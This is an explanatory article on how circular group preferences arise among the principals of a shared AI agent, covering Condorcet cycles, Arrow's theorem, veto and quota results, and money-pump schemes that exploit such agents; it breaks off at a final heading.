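# Circular group preferences and the exploitation of AI agents that serve many principals

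## How can a group's preferences be circular when each member's are not?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as booking travel or scheduling meetings, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Most agents serve one person. An agent that serves several people needs a way to turn their differing preferences into a single choice, such as which trip to book or when to meet. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions together, has dealt with this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for voters and committees. One of its oldest findings is that even when every member of a group ranks the options consistently, a majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A.

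### Agents with several principals

An agent's *principals* are the people and organisations on whose behalf it acts. AI researchers and companies have borrowed the term from economics. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and for whom it should act. People whose interests merely deserve consideration, such as the other side in a negotiation, are not principals. Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build on the model, then the users of their products, in roughly that order. An order of authority like this settles many conflicts without a vote, but the members of a household, or colleagues of the same rank, usually have no such order.

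Companies now sell or test assistants for such groups. *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced in September 2026 that Google was opening its experimental agent CC to groups, starting with families. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that up to six people can share one CC. The agent has its own Google account and sees only what each member chooses to show it. It keeps the family calendar and draws up meal plans, but does not make payments by itself. Eleven days after Google's announcement, SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) announced versions of the company's Grok assistant that a whole team can share at work.

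The language models behind such products were developed around a single user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training data put every instruction under one "user" role, and that the chat interfaces it tested offered no separate roles for different people. It tested 26 models on tasks with several users, and even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' aims conflicted. These tasks did have right answers, such as following a chief executive's order over an engineer's, or scheduling a meeting when everyone required could attend. The paper left the general problem of combining preferences to later work. That problem had already come up in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which considers a robot that acts for any number of people while still learning what they want. When the principals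 want different things and none outranks the others, an agent can understand all their wishes correctly and still not know what to do.

### Three plans and three principals

Take three people of equal standing who share an assistant and ask it to choose a holiday. (The situation is a textbook one. In David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a purchasing agent has to pick a destination for Alice, Bob and Cory.) The assistant has found three plans, A, B and C, and the principals rank them as follows:

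- Principal 1: A over B over C
- Principal 2: B over C over A
- Principal 3: C over A over B

Each of these people has a *preference relation*, which specifies, for every pair of options, which one the person prefers or whether they find the two equally good. Each relation is also *transitive*, meaning that if the person prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third. Principal 1 may be judging the plans by price, principal 2 by weather and principal 3 by journey length, and each may have ranked them correctly by that standard.

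Suppose the assistant now compares the plans two at a time and, for each of the three pairs, picks the plan that more members prefer. This is a sensible method because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and counts a change of vote in favor of the option it moves toward.

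| Comparison | Prefer the first plan | Prefer the second plan | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | principals 1 and 3 | principal 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| B against C | principals 1 and 2 | principal 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| C against A | principals 2 and 3 | principal 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The *margin* of plan X over plan Y is the number of principals who prefer X minus the number who prefer Y. Dividing the margin by the size of the group gives a share, which is one third here. Under the *majority relation*, X is above Y whenever this margin is positive, so A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A.

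Such a circle is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French thinker who set out the paradox in his 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. Large groups can have these cycles too. If a million people are split evenly among the three rankings, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a paper on comparing AI agents, presents the same arithmetic with grids of numbers. Each of three raters gets a grid with +1 wherever the rater prefers the row's option to the column's, and −1 wherever the rater prefers the column's. Averaging the three grids gives the margins. The entries for A over B are +1, −1 and +1, which average to one third. The entries for B over C and for C over A are the same numbers in a different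 order, so they also average to one third. The averaged grid therefore puts A over B, B over C and C over A, which is not a ranking, even though each rater's grid describes one.

The group's preferences can be circular because a different pair of principals makes up each majority. Principal 1 prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity principal 1 must also prefer A to C. In the group, principals 1 and 3 form the majority for A over B, while principals 1 and 2 form the majority for B over C. Only principal 1 belongs to both majorities, so only principal 1 has to prefer A to C. The other two are free to prefer C to A, and because both do, the group prefers C to A by two to one.

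A circle of three options cannot form when the majorities are large enough. If more than three quarters of a group prefer A to B and more than three quarters prefer B to C, then more than half hold both preferences, so they also prefer A to C. The limit is actually lower than three quarters. A person with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would make that person's own preferences circular. Across the whole group, support for the three statements can therefore add up to at most 200 per cent, and the weakest of the three can never exceed two thirds. The three principals reach this limit on all three comparisons, so their circle is as strong as a circle of three options can be. Most real circles would be weaker on at least one comparison.

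### Why the circle leaves no best plan

An individual with a transitive ranking always has something to aim for. Principal 1 can be given A, principal 2 can be given B, and neither could then ask for anything better. Michael Morreau draws the contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), using these same three rankings. Each person's preferences have a maximum, but the majority preferences have none. If the assistant books A, two of its three principals would rather have C. If it books C, two would rather have B, and if it books B, two would rather have A. Whatever it does, it faces a majority with a definite request for something else that was available. (Morreau's entry goes on to the theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which extends the difficulty well beyond majority voting.)

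A Condorcet cycle is therefore different from a tie. In the cycle, two of the three principals ask the assistant to change an A booking to a C booking. If A and C were tied, equal numbers would want each, and no majority would ask for that change.

When plans A, B and C are all available, the group has no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority comparison. Whether there is one depends on the *menu*, the set of options available at the moment of choice. If only two of the three plans are available, there is a winner, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Adding an option can also create a winner. Suppose the assistant finds a fourth plan, D, which all three principals rank first. D beats each of the other plans by three votes to none, so the assistant can book it without overruling anyone. The group's preferences among A, B and C are still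 circular, but this does no harm while D is available.

Transitivity is in fact more than the assistant needs in order to find a plan that no majority wants to leave. Let a fourth principal join the group and share principal 1's ranking. A now beats B by three to one, B beats C by three to one, and A and C draw at two against two. This majority relation is still not transitive, since A over B and B over C should have put A over C. But it is *acyclic*, which means that no chain of majority wins leads back to its starting point. A is unbeaten, and the assistant can settle on it without any majority objecting. (Under the strict definition A is not quite a Condorcet winner, because it only draws with C, though some writers let draws count.)

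If preferences over a finite menu are acyclic, at least one option is unbeaten. Someone who starts at any option and keeps moving to one that beats it can never return to an earlier option, because the preferences contain no cycles. Since the menu is finite, the moves must eventually end, and they can end only at an option that nothing beats. With the original three principals, the group's preferences form a cycle, so the moves never end.

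### An inconsistent person, a divided group, and an agent

An individual can have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they judge each pair on whichever feature stands out. If a friend pointed out the circle, the person might well decide that one of the three preferences was a mistake.

None of the three principals has made an error of that kind. Each disagrees with exactly one of the three majority results and can explain why: principal 1 rejects C over A, principal 2 rejects A over B, and principal 3 rejects B over C. So none of them holds the circular view. "The group prefers A to B" is shorthand for a count of votes, and asking the group to correct its error would mean asking people to change tastes that contain no error. The circle doesn't oblige them to do anything, either. Three friends in this position can go on arguing, travel separately or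 stay at home.

An assistant that acts on the majority relation is one actor with one set of bookings and, if its principals allow it to spend, one budget. Saying that it prefers A to B means that if it holds B and someone offers it A, it will switch. The circle in the votes therefore governs the conduct of a single party that outsiders can do business with. If a committee moved from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, it would probably notice, and somebody would complain. A program that checks each offer only against the majority relation will not detect the loop unless its designers have made it keep track of its moves. The problem of circular group preferences in AI concerns this kind of agent, and it can arise even when all the principals are consistent and all the majority counts are accurate.

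A group's preferences can also enter an AI system without a vote at the moment of choice. Developers commonly train language models on the judgements of annotators, who compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators truly disagree, training on their judgements combines conflicting preferences into one as well as estimating which answer is better. The basic quantity in their survey is the share of annotators who prefer one answer to another. If that share is P, the margin is P minus (1 − P), or 2P − 1, so the two-thirds majorities of the holiday case again give a margin of one third. These shares can form a circle just as the principals' votes do. The usual training method fits a single score to each answer, and scores cannot form a circle. The disagreement is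 still in the data, but the method has resolved it in some way that the annotators did not choose.

An agent that acts on circular preferences runs two risks. If it will pay a small fee for each switch to a plan it prefers, a trader can take it from C to B to A and back to C, leaving it with its original plan and less money. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. If the agent compares the plans two at a time and drops the loser each time, whoever sets the order of the comparisons, the *agenda*, can decide which plan is left at the end.

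## Is majority rule to blame, or do other ways of combining rankings fail too?

Majority voting produced the circle among the three holiday plans, so a designer might try combining the principals' rankings in another way. The new rule could give some principals more votes than others, require more than a bare majority, or award points for high places. Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda studied such rules one at a time. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet and proved that no rule meets them all.

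### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow's setting has n principals and a fixed set of options. Each principal i has a ranking Rᵢ, possibly with ties. "x Rᵢ y" means i finds x at least as good as y, and "x Pᵢ y" means i strictly prefers x. A *profile* (R₁, …, Rₙ) lists every principal's ranking. A rule f turns each profile into a relation R for the group, and P stands for the group's strict preference.

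| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result whatever rankings the principals have | f has a value for every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties | For all x, y, z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If every principal strictly prefers x to y, so does the group | If x Pᵢ y for all i, then x P y |
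| Non-dictatorship | No principal's strict preferences always become the group's | There is no k such that x Pₖ y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the principals rank those two | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* rank x and y alike for every i, then R and R* rank x and y alike |

By *Arrow's theorem*, no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of principals. Majority voting violates only social ordering, while copying principal 1's ranking violates only non-dictatorship.

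### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence is the least familiar of the five conditions and the one that critics most often reject. Borda's rule violates it. An option's *Borda score* is the number of options each principal ranks below it, summed over the principals, and the group ranks the options by score. In an example from *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020), two of five voters rank C over B over A, and the other three rank A over C over B. C scores 7, A scores 6 and B scores 2, so the group puts C above A. Now suppose the three switch to ranking A over B over C. None of the voters has changed how they rank A against C, but C's score falls to 4 while A's stays at 6, so the group now puts A above C.

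One argument for independence is that those three voters all want A, so they would have a reason to report this change even if it were false. When someone raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that he meant his scheme for honest people. Independence also has a practical benefit, because an assistant choosing between A and C has to ask its principals only about those two options. Arrow argued that nobody can observe preferences among options that are not available.

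But an option can be "irrelevant" in this sense and still be available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Gerry Mackie's example of the American presidential election of 2000. Ralph Nader was on the ballot, yet independence forbids using voters' opinions of him to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, object that the significance of a majority for one option over another depends on how people rank the other options. Suppose two principals rank A over B over C and one ranks B over A over C. Two of the three prefer A to B, so putting A above B seems right. In the holiday profile A also leads B by two to one, but B leads C and C leads A by the same margin. A rule that treats all people alike and all options alike cannot put A above B there without also putting B above C and C above A. Independence requires the same verdict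 on A and B in both cases. This seems a good reason to doubt the condition, though giving it up still has drawbacks.

### How the deciding group shrinks to one person

The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. A group of principals is *decisive* if, whenever all its members strictly prefer one option to another, the rule ranks the two options the same way, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the group of all principals is decisive. Two further steps, which *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion and group contraction, then show that a single principal is decisive and therefore a dictator.

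Field expansion means that power over one pair of options spreads to every pair. Suppose a group G gets A ranked over B even when everyone outside G wants the opposite. Let the members of G rank A over B over C, and let everyone else rank B above both A and C, with A and C in any order. The rule ranks A over B because G does, and B over C because everyone does, so by transitivity it ranks A over C. By independence, that result depends only on how individuals rank A against C. Since the outsiders could rank those two either way, G is decisive for A over C. Similar arguments extend G's power to all the other pairs.

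Group contraction means that a decisive group of two or more always contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and hand out the three rankings from the holiday example:

- G₁: A over B over C
- G₂: B over C over A
- Everyone outside G: C over A over B

All of G prefers B to C, so the rule puts B over C. Suppose it also puts A over C. Only G₁ prefers A to C, so G₁ has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive by field expansion. If the rule does not put A over C, then C ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above A by transitivity. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so in that case G₂ is decisive.

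If we start with all the principals and repeatedly split the decisive group, each time keeping a part that is still decisive, we eventually reach a group of one, because the number of principals is finite. That one person is a dictator.

Majority rule is therefore not especially to blame for the circle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, restate the theorem: any rule that meets the other four conditions produces a circle for some profile. They also prove that for some profile the circle runs through every option, so that no option comes first. However, their circles may contain ties, as long as at least one step is strict, and some circles with ties still leave an agent a reasonable choice. If A ties with B, B ties with C and C ranks above A, the agent can choose C, because no option ranks above it.

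### Asking for less than a full ranking

An agent can choose without a full social ordering. It can use a *quasi-transitive* relation, in which the group's strict preferences are transitive but its ties need not be. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that quasi-transitivity is enough for a kind of consistency that Arrow had wanted from transitivity. If an agent divides the options into batches, chooses from each batch, and then chooses again among the options it picked, the result does not depend on how it made the batches.

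Field expansion still works under this weaker condition, but group contraction fails. If B is above C and C ties with A, B need not be above A, so neither half of the group has to be decisive. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that with at least three options, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and a group relation that is complete and quasi-transitive, there is always a set of *oligarchs* among the principals. The group strictly prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers y to x. The rule is a dictatorship if there is only one oligarch, and requires unanimous consent if every principal is one. If all three holiday principals are oligarchs, A, B and C all tie, because the principals disagree about every pair of plans.

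An even weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences be acyclic, which is all the assistant needs to find an unbeaten plan on every menu. A rule that meets this requirement need not create an oligarchy, but it can still give someone a veto. *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* (Blau and Deb, 1977) considers acyclic rules that satisfy independence, treat all options alike (*neutrality*), and never count added support against an option (*monotonicity*). It shows that if there are at least as many options as principals, every such rule gives at least one principal a veto, meaning that whenever that principal strictly prefers x to y, the group cannot strictly prefer y to x.

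To see why, suppose none of the three principals in the holiday example had a veto. Neutrality and monotonicity would then let any two who agreed overrule the third on any pair of plans. The two-to-one majorities would win all three comparisons, and the group's preferences would again be circular.

When there are fewer options than principals, the veto may belong to a bloc. If the principals are divided into as many blocs as there are options, at least one bloc has a veto. With five options and five blocs of equal size, a fifth of the principals can block a preference, and if the rule treats principals alike, any fifth can. Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, but an assistant is more likely to have few principals and many options, such as six family members choosing among a hundred flights. In that case, a single person has the veto.

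Dropping neutrality and monotonicity does not help much. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) assumed only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They found that when options outnumber principals, some principal can veto at least a certain share of all pairs of options, and that this share approaches 100 per cent as the number of options grows.

Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972), in *General possibility theorems for group decisions*, had already derived a veto for acyclic rules so responsive that one changed vote breaks a tie. Duggan (2016) assumes far less responsiveness. If there are three or more options and an acyclic rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto, somebody has a veto over every pair when a switch by roughly a third of the voters in the same direction always breaks a tie. An acyclic rule that meets these conditions but gives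 nobody such a veto must therefore sometimes leave a tie unbroken after roughly a third of the voters switch in the same direction.

### How large a majority has to be

Under a supermajority rule with quota q, the group prefers X to Y only if at least q of its n principals do. If neither option reaches the quota, the group has no preference between them, so these rules leave many ties. A high enough quota prevents circular preferences. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found the exact limit, and his result also covers other rules.

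A set of principals is *winning* if its members can settle any pair of options by agreeing. The *Nakamura number* of a rule is the smallest number of winning sets that have no member in common. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) states that group preferences are acyclic for every profile of individual preferences exactly when there are fewer options than this number. In a circular group preference, a winning set supports each step. If there are fewer steps than the Nakamura number, some principal belongs to all of those sets and agrees with every step, so that principal's own preferences would have to be circular.

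Suppose the group ranks one option above another only when at least q of its n principals do. A circle of k options then requires k such winning sets, one for each step. No principal can belong to all of them, because that principal's own ranking would be circular. Each winning set leaves out at most n − q principals, so k sets can exclude everyone only if k(n − q) is at least n. Circles therefore cannot occur with fewer than n/(n − q) options.

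| Quota | n/(n − q) | Most options with no possible circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3/1 = 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 12 | 12/5 = 2.4 | 2 |
| 9 of 12 | 12/3 = 4 | 3 |
| 11 of 12 | 12/1 = 12 | 11 |

If 2 of 3 principals must agree, three options are enough for a circle, as in the holiday example, where no principal belongs to all three majorities. If 11 of 12 must agree, it takes twelve winning sets, each leaving out a different person, before nobody is in all of them, so a circle can't form with eleven options. With twelve, it can form if each principal's ranking starts one place further round the same loop than the one before. Each principal then rejects only one step, a different one for each, so 11 of the 12 support every step.

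But the 11-of-12 rule also lets any two principals block a preference that the other ten share. Holliday and Kelley consider the necessary quotas impractically high for more than a few options. If twelve colleagues ask an agent to compare 50 hotels, the quota has to be above 98 per cent, so all twelve must agree.

### Preferences that fit on a line

All these results allow the principals to rank the options in any order, but real rankings are often more restricted. Suppose a household asks its assistant to set the heating to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. One person likes it as warm as possible, another as cool as possible, and a third prefers 20, then 22, then 18. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with three bears and their porridge.) These rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed on one line, the same for everyone, so that each person has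 a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the majority relation is always transitive if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked on the same line. Its top option is the median voter's favourite, here 20 degrees.

Single-peaked rankings prevent circles, which is easiest to see when no individual has ties. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if A beats B and B beats C, someone belongs to both majorities and ranks C last of the three. In a circle, the same reasoning applies to each option, so each must be last on somebody's list. But with single-peaked rankings nobody puts the middle option last, so no circle can form. An odd number of voters also rules out draws, and a majority relation with no draws and no circles is a ranking. In the holiday example, principal 1 puts C last, principal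 2 puts A last and principal 3 puts B last, so the options can't be arranged on a line that makes all three rankings single-peaked. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves checking this to the reader as an exercise.

With an even number of voters, draws can make the majority ranking inconsistent. Suppose one principal ranks C over A over B and another ranks B over C over A, so both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A draws with B and B draws with C, yet both principals prefer C to A. The assistant can still choose C, which is unbeaten. If it needs a full ranking, its designer can use Hervé Moulin's idea of adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line.

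Single-peakedness is much less reliable when options differ in several ways. A mid-priced plan may be somebody's last choice because the journey is long. Even simple wishes can then produce a circular group preference. Suppose the assistant must divide a $900 travel budget among its three principals, each of whom just wants a larger share. Any two shares determine the third, so the choice has two dimensions.

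| Division | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $600 | $300 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $600 | $300 |
| Z | $300 | $0 | $600 |

Principals 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, principals 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and principals 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. No other division would settle the disagreement, because in any division at least one principal has money, and the other two would gain by taking it and sharing it.

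Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to fitting along a single line. But an assistant cannot rely on that, so if it has agreed to choose for the group, it needs a way to choose when the rankings do not fit.

### What a designer can give up

A designer who will not restrict the principals' rankings or ignore their unanimous wishes can keep majority voting and accept that the agent's preferences will sometimes be circular. The alternative is to concentrate power in one principal, an oligarchy or a set of people with vetoes. This is reasonable for some agents. For example, a company may want its assistant to follow the manager whenever colleagues disagree. Concentrating power is harder to defend when the principals are equals, and if they all have vetoes, the agent may have no group preference to act on.

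Giving up independence keeps the ranking and spreads power among the voters, but it makes the choice depend on which options are available. In the five-voter Borda example, C leads A by 7 points to 6 while B is available. If B sells out and the assistant counts again without it, A leads C by 3 to 2, though nobody has changed their mind. The assistant could keep counting B, but then opinions about an unavailable plan would decide between A and C, and someone would have to choose which unavailable plans to count.

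The remaining option is to ask the principals for more than rankings. They could grade each plan as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the assistant could rank the plans by their median grade. With an odd number of principals, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions as restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left grading out. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" may be another's "poor", a similar impossibility applies. Numerical utilities, which a rule might add up, have a similar limit. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people.

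## How can a trader take money from an agent with circular preferences?

If a designer keeps majority voting and accepts that it will occasionally produce circular preferences, somebody may try to profit from them. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of such a scheme in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey. Levy retells it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. A Mr. S would rather be a full professor on $5,000 than an associate professor on $5,500, and would rather be an associate professor than an assistant professor on $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. His department head moves him from assistant to associate professor for $25, then to full professor for another $25, and then offers him the assistant post again for a further payment. The name "money pump" goes back to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman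 and Phillips.

Mr. S's circular preferences are his own, but an agent can also get them from other people. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a "dedicated democrat" who prefers whatever most people prefer. If the majority's preferences are circular, so are the democrat's. The same is true of the assistant that books a holiday for three principals by majority vote.

### One lap around the three plans

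Suppose each principal values their top plan at 10, their middle plan at 6 and their last plan at 0, in the same unit of money as the trader's fees. Principal 1 still ranks A over B over C, principal 2 ranks B over C over A, and principal 3 ranks C over A over B. The assistant has booked plan A. A trader offers to replace A with C, then C with B, and then B with A, charging each principal a fee of 1 for each swap.

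| Swap | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | −10 − 1 = −11 | +6 − 1 = +5 | +4 − 1 = +3 | 2 to 1 for |
| C to B | +6 − 1 = +5 | +4 − 1 = +3 | −10 − 1 = −11 | 2 to 1 for |
| B to A | +4 − 1 = +3 | −10 − 1 = −11 | +6 − 1 = +5 | 2 to 1 for |
| Whole lap | −3 | −3 | −3 | |

The assistant ends with plan A, as it began, and each principal is 3 poorer. The result is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another available outcome, here keeping A and refusing to trade, is better for every principal. Each principal gains a total of 8 from the two votes they win and loses 11 from the one they lose.

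The trader can charge a much higher fee. In each swap, the two principals in the majority gain at least 4 each, and one of them gains exactly 4, so both will vote for the swap as long as the fee is below 4 per principal. At just under 4, a lap costs each principal almost 12, which is more than the difference of 10 between their best and worst plans. Every principal would have been better off getting their last choice for free. If the principals value money the same way after paying as before, the trader can start a second lap immediately.

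### What the pump needs

The trader has to offer one new plan at a time, so that the assistant compares it only with the current booking. If the assistant could choose among all the outcomes at once, it would never pick "A, and everyone 3 poorer", because all three principals prefer A for free. But by the time the trader offers A back, A for free is no longer available. An assistant that watches for better deals and checks each one as it arrives compares plans this way.

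A majority must also still gain from each swap after the fee. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short forum post, points out that an agent could have a circle so delicate that any possible fee would break it. In the holiday example, any fee below 4 leaves the circle intact. Large majorities do not protect the agent. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz constructs a circle of a hundred options in which 99 of 100 considerations favor each step. If each consideration were a principal, 99 people would vote for each swap, and a trader could collect a hundred fees each time around the circle.

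The amount the trader can take also depends on who pays the fee. When all three principals share it equally, the trader can take almost 12 per swap, though the two who vote for the swap gain only 10 between them. This is possible because the third, who did not want the swap, also pays a third of the fee. Charging only those who vote in favor would reduce the loss but not end it, since each principal votes for two swaps per lap and would pay for both. The pump would stop if the winners had to compensate the loser, because they gain 10 and the loser loses 10, which would leave nothing for a fee.

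The trader must be able to keep making offers and to sell back what the agent gave up. A holiday booking works if the assistant can cancel and remake it, but if plan A sells out after the first swap, the trader can't complete the circle. Repeated trading is easier with an AI assistant than with a committee, because the assistant can evaluate a new offer in seconds and doesn't get tired of rebooking. An agent such as Google's CC, which does not make payments by itself, would have to ask a person to pay each fee, and that person might become suspicious.

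Finally, the agent must lack memory, foresight or both. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another forum post, argues that the standard argument treats every choice as the last the agent will ever make. A software agent can easily keep a log. If the assistant refuses to buy back any plan it has already given up, it accepts C and B, refuses A, and stops after two fees. This limits the loss, but principal 3 is left with their last choice and a bill for 2. The assistant must also turn down A even though two of its principals want it, so it no longer acts on the majority relation alone. The log works only if every copy of the assistant that can trade for the group shares it.

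### Looking ahead

In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that a person who foresees the whole scheme will stop trading. Decision theorists make this precise with *backward induction*, in which an agent works out what it would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to decide the choice before it, and continues back to the start.

Suppose the principals know that the trader will make the three offers in the table and will leave as soon as they refuse one. If they reached the last offer, principals 1 and 3 would vote to swap B for A. Accepting B for C would therefore leave the group with A after paying three fees, while refusing would leave it with C after paying one. Principals 2 and 3 prefer to keep C. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A for free and C for one fee, and principals 2 and 3 vote for C. The group trades once and stops. Principal 1 is unhappy with the result, but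 the group has not paid for something it already had.

Rabinowicz found a way around this defence in 1997, by making the trader persistent. The trader will make exactly three offers, and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Refusing therefore no longer ends the trading. At the last offer, whatever the group holds, a majority wants the next plan in the circle and accepts. Knowing this, a majority also accepts the offer before it, since one more swap moves the final result one step further round the circle. When the trader opens with C for A, the principals thus expect two later swaps whatever they do. Accepting leads to three swaps and refusing leads to two:

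- Three swaps: plan A and three fees, worth 7, −3 and 3 to principals 1, 2 and 3
- Two swaps: plan B and two fees, worth 4, 8 and −2

Principals 1 and 3 vote to accept, and the group trades through the whole cycle back to A. All the principals can foresee the loss, but no vote lets the group guarantee that it keeps A and pays nothing.

However, the argument assumes that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later, even after it has made an irrational choice. Backward induction tells the agent to accept the opening offer. If it refuses anyway, it has acted irrationally by its own standards and may reasonably doubt that it will choose rationally next time. Dougherty raises this objection in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and offers a pump that doesn't require such trust. His agent starts with one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and trades one pint at a time.

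Suppose the group in the holiday case holds three vouchers, one each for plans A, B and C, and each principal values a voucher at 10, 6 or 0 regardless of what else the group holds. The trader offers three exchanges, an A voucher for a C voucher, a C for a B, and a B for an A, again for a fee of 1 each. The gains and losses are the same as in the table above. Principal 2 gains 5 from exchanging A for C whether or not the other exchanges go ahead, so they don't need to predict the other exchanges. The same is true of every other vote. All three exchanges pass, so the group ends up with its original vouchers and less money.

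Dougherty concedes that his pump does not work on a single holiday, because the group cannot hold several copies of it, or on people whose taste for one voucher depends on the other vouchers. The pump also requires that a choice now does not influence later choices. That's a strong assumption for a group, because principals can trade votes. If all three agree to oppose the exchanges they like, they all save their fees.

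Even without such deals or a trader, foresight can leave voters badly off. Xia, Conitzer and Lang's *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* studies voters who decide a series of yes-or-no issues by majority, know one another's preferences and look ahead perfectly. Ten issues give 1,024 possible combinations of decisions. For any group of at least 201 voters, there are preferences that lead them to a combination that is worse for every voter than 969 of the others. This is an extreme case, constructed to show what is possible, so it doesn't show how often groups end up there. But it does show that an agent can't be sure of protecting its principals just by letting them, or itself, think further ahead.

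### Paying to keep what you have

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) designed the *upfront money pump*, which works on a single indivisible option and avoids most of the trouble with backward induction. In the version below, the agent starts with A, a majority vote decides each step, and only the first offer carries a fee.

```
Vote 1: pay 1 each to keep A and end the trading?
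├─ yes → A, everyone 1 poorer
└─ no  → Vote 2: swap A for B?
         ├─ yes → B
         └─ no  → Vote 3: swap A for C?
                  ├─ yes → C
                  └─ no  → A, nothing paid
```

The group pays to keep A even though it could refuse every offer and keep A for nothing. Working backwards through the votes shows why. The numbers are each principal's values for the two outcomes they expect at each vote.

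| Vote | Expected outcomes | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C or free A | 0 or 10 | 6 or 0 | 10 or 6 | C |
| 2 | B or C | 6 or 0 | 10 or 6 | 0 or 10 | B |
| 1 | Paid-for A or B | 9 or 6 | −1 or 10 | 5 or 0 | Paid-for A |

So the money pump still works. Principals 1 and 3 vote to pay because they expect B otherwise, and the group pays 3 in total to keep the plan it already had. The fee can again rise to just under 4 per principal. If the trader also charges for the later swaps, so that C costs one fee and B costs two, the group will pay three fees to keep A, or almost 12 per principal. Longer lists of offers raise the price further. In a "ruinous" version, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz raise the price by one cent per step, until an individual with circular preferences pays more than a million dollars at the start.

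This pump requires less trust in the agent's future rationality than the one with repeated offers, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson proves the result for an individual by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay for A, and then rational to refuse B. The agent could then trust itself to take C at the end. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B was not rational. A rational agent that refused to pay for A would therefore take B. Since it prefers paid-for A to B, refusing to pay was not rational either. The proof does not require the assumption that the agent stays rational after an irrational choice.

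For a group, the predictions are about other people. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, show that such predictions settle the outcome in votes of this kind if all voters have strict preferences and know one another's. Repeatedly removing the ways of voting that never do better than some alternative, and sometimes do worse, then leads to a single outcome. Real principals might not know one another's rankings, so they could miss the reason for paying. An assistant that has collected all three rankings reaches the same result as the foresighted voters if it looks ahead using the majority relation.

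In one respect, the pump is harder for the group to resist than for an individual. At the last choice, an individual with circular preferences could keep A through willpower. Principal 1 wants to keep A at that point and feels no inner conflict, but cannot stop principals 2 and 3 from voting for C.

### Can the agent commit itself?

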